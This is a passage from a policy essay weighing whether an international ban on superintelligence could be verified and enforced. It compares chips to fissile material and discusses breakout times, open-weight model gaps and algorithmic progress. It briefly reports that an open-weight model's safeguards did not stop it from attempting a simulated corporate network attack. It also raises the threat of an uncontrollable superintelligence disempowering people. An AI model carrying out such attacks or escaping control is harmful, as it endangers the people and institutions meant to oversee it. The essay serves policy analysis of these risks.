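The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to give other governments a year's warning. A limit on AI training could give similar warning if a developer had to start from nothing. Under the draft treaty, a developer with the largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites would need about two years to reach the limit for a new model.

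Someone who starts with a finished model needs far less time. Maier notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in Moonshot's further training. That training raised its hacking score from 33.3 to 81 per cent, even with the security material removed. A rule that covered only the training of new models from scratch would not have applied to this change.

Official testers had already tried Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Its successor shows that a low score on one test guarantees little about what the same base model can become.

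Publishing a model's weights also makes a late ban much harder to enforce, since nobody can recall the copies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, were 93 and 177 days behind the best closed models. If companies first sold a dangerous closed model in January and the 93-day gap stayed the same, anyone might be able to download one of similar ability by April. By comparison, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months after the Salisbury attack just to add Novichok to their lists.

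Moonshot defends such a gap as useful. It says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people check old software for flaws. This is a reasonable defence of releasing a hacking tool gradually, because programmers can fix flaws in the meantime, but three months would help little against a system that people could not control at all.

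Supporters of a ban can answer that it should take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. The ban would then restrict training, which takes time and equipment, and inspectors would not have to track down copies of a finished model. The draft treaty is based on this reasoning, and its supporters acknowledge that a model already capable of catastrophe would require controls on use as well.

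They also acknowledge that leaving the world's AI chips in place could let a country break out of the ban dangerously quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The draft keeps the chips so people can continue using AI, and relies on inspectors and a firm response from other governments to make up for the shorter warning time.

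A ban by one country would buy even less time. In 2025 the same researchers estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Judging by Raschka's figure, the gap for publicly released models is now closer to three months.

### Vaynman and Volpe's forecast

Nuclear inspections are the best precedent for detecting violations without exposing too much of a country's military. States accept them partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspecting AI to reveal a lot, and forecast that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges".

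They argue that military AI will probably look the same as civilian AI from outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armies and businesses will use AI for so many purposes that this access would expose secrets far beyond what the agreement covers. In their terms, AI has low distinguishability and high integration, and they found only one agreement on a technology with that combination, the Biological Weapons Convention.

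Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to restrict how states use AI than which systems they have. A rule against using AI to attack hospitals, for example, would let other countries judge an attack without seeing the software. Vaynman and Volpe accept that states could respond only after the damage was done, but think this risk may be tolerable. It may be for many military uses, but not for a superintelligence that killed or disempowered the people who were supposed to respond.

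Vaynman and Volpe's forecast also goes beyond their data. Their study covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not technologies that only support or improve them. They describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities, so by their own rule much of it would have been excluded.

The forecast could still be right, because the closest case in the study is cyber weapons, which are also software, and states have reached no arms control agreement on them. But a general ban on superintelligence would pose a different problem from a ban on military AI. It would cover both armies and companies, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted computing, rather than an army's system from a bank's.

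### Chips compared with fissile material

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. Supporters of a ban therefore want inspectors to track chips much as they track uranium. The comparison works better for some properties than for others:

| Property | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large, specialised plants | A few very advanced factories |
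| Physical signature | Radioactive | None comparable |
| Permitted uses | Mainly reactor fuel | Running existing AI models and other heavy computing |
| Amount needed for the banned product | About 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's yardstick | Probably thousands of chips, but falling |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with a model's weights can copy them |

Hatz describes work on computing power that highlights how it differs from nuclear material in radiation and copying. That work borrows the general logic of controlling an input, not the details of nuclear safeguards. Vermeer notes that nuclear controls concentrate on physical things such as bomb material and missiles, while AI development produces software and weights. These are as easy to copy as the encryption programs that defeated American export controls.

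Kaplan doubts that inspectors could learn much from finding a data centre, since the building might process shopping orders or stream films. Tracking chips answers part of this objection, because a company does not need thousands of top AI chips to stream films. But it might well need them to run an existing chatbot for millions of customers, and a satellite photograph cannot show whether the chips are doing that or training a new model.

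Inspectors would therefore have to enter data centres. According to the draft treaty, they would probably need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report what a chip is doing. The treaty's supporters admit that this access could expose sensitive information. A large data centre may hold the work of many companies and possibly of government agencies, so states would face much the same conflict between detection and secrecy that helped to defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

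Researchers disagree about whether technology can resolve this conflict. According to one study in Hatz's review, verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying nuclear agreements, provided that governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the problems may have no technical solution. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly on advanced AI, along the lines of the Baruch Plan, partly because it would need less intrusive monitoring. But a monopoly would require states to give up more sovereignty than they were willing to in 1946.

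### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. Uranium inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb is fairly stable.

If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, then at that rate the same job would take about 370 chips three years from now and about 41 in five years, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time. Within six years it would fit on 16 chips, the number that the draft treaty lets anyone run outside a monitored site. With faster chips, this would happen sooner.

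Progress can also come in jumps. The draft treaty's supporters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and inspectors might get no warning of the next such jump.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the legal limit on computation as methods improve. Regulators would give models a broad set of tests, and when a model reached a given score with less computation than before, they would reduce the limit to match. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would subject more machines, including smaller ones, to inspection. If the trend continued for long enough, regulators would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which even the draft treaty's supporters consider unacceptable.

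They rely on the treaty's research ban to prevent this, and think governments could enforce it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. History gives this some support, since a defector gave Western governments their first inside account of Biopreparat. But he came forward at least 15 years after the programme began, and an AI researcher can test many ideas without the kind of laboratory that biological weapons research needs.

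### Detection without enforcement

Detecting a violation is only useful if somebody acts on it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates can investigate and report but depend on states to punish violations. When inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended the country's voting rights, but Russia blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council. The United States and China, whose compliance with an AI ban would matter most, have the same veto.

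Supporters of a ban accept that enforcement might require force. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes are a poor model because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result, since it would destroy the chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere. Attacking a data centre in China or the United States would also be very different from attacking one in a small country.

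Wasil concludes, more modestly, that because compliance with treaties rises and falls, a ban should aim to give researchers time to make advanced AI safe, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than delay it permanently. The nuclear treaty has lasted more than 50 years, but Iran kept to its enrichment limits for only three and a half years.

### How far the nuclear analogy helps

Many critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different. According to Hatz, they point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid repeating failures such as the Baruch Plan, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

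That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to the argument from precedent. The nuclear treaty's success is evidence that an AI ban could work only if AI shares the features that made the treaty succeed. The most important was that making bomb material took a large industrial effort that inspectors could find and visit.

### Which claims carry the argument

Supporters can fix some weaknesses in the argument by redesigning the ban. If nobody can define superintelligence precisely, supporters can set the limit well below it and accept the loss of some useful AI. If a permitted model can be converted into a dangerous one too quickly, they can restrict training before a dangerous model exists. Both changes make the ban more burdensome but still possible.

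Careful wording can't make a ban work if the major powers are unwilling to stop or if secret training can't be detected, so the argument from precedent depends mainly on those two questions. The record on willingness is discouraging, because the states that gave up nuclear weapons were weaker than the ones that would have to give up superintelligence. A shared belief that superintelligence would kill its makers could make these stronger states willing to stop, but no earlier ban has had to rely on such a belief.

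The record on detection is better, as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips. Vermeer similarly concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that poses grave risks, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If better algorithms remove the need for that equipment, the closest precedent becomes encryption, which governments failed to contain.
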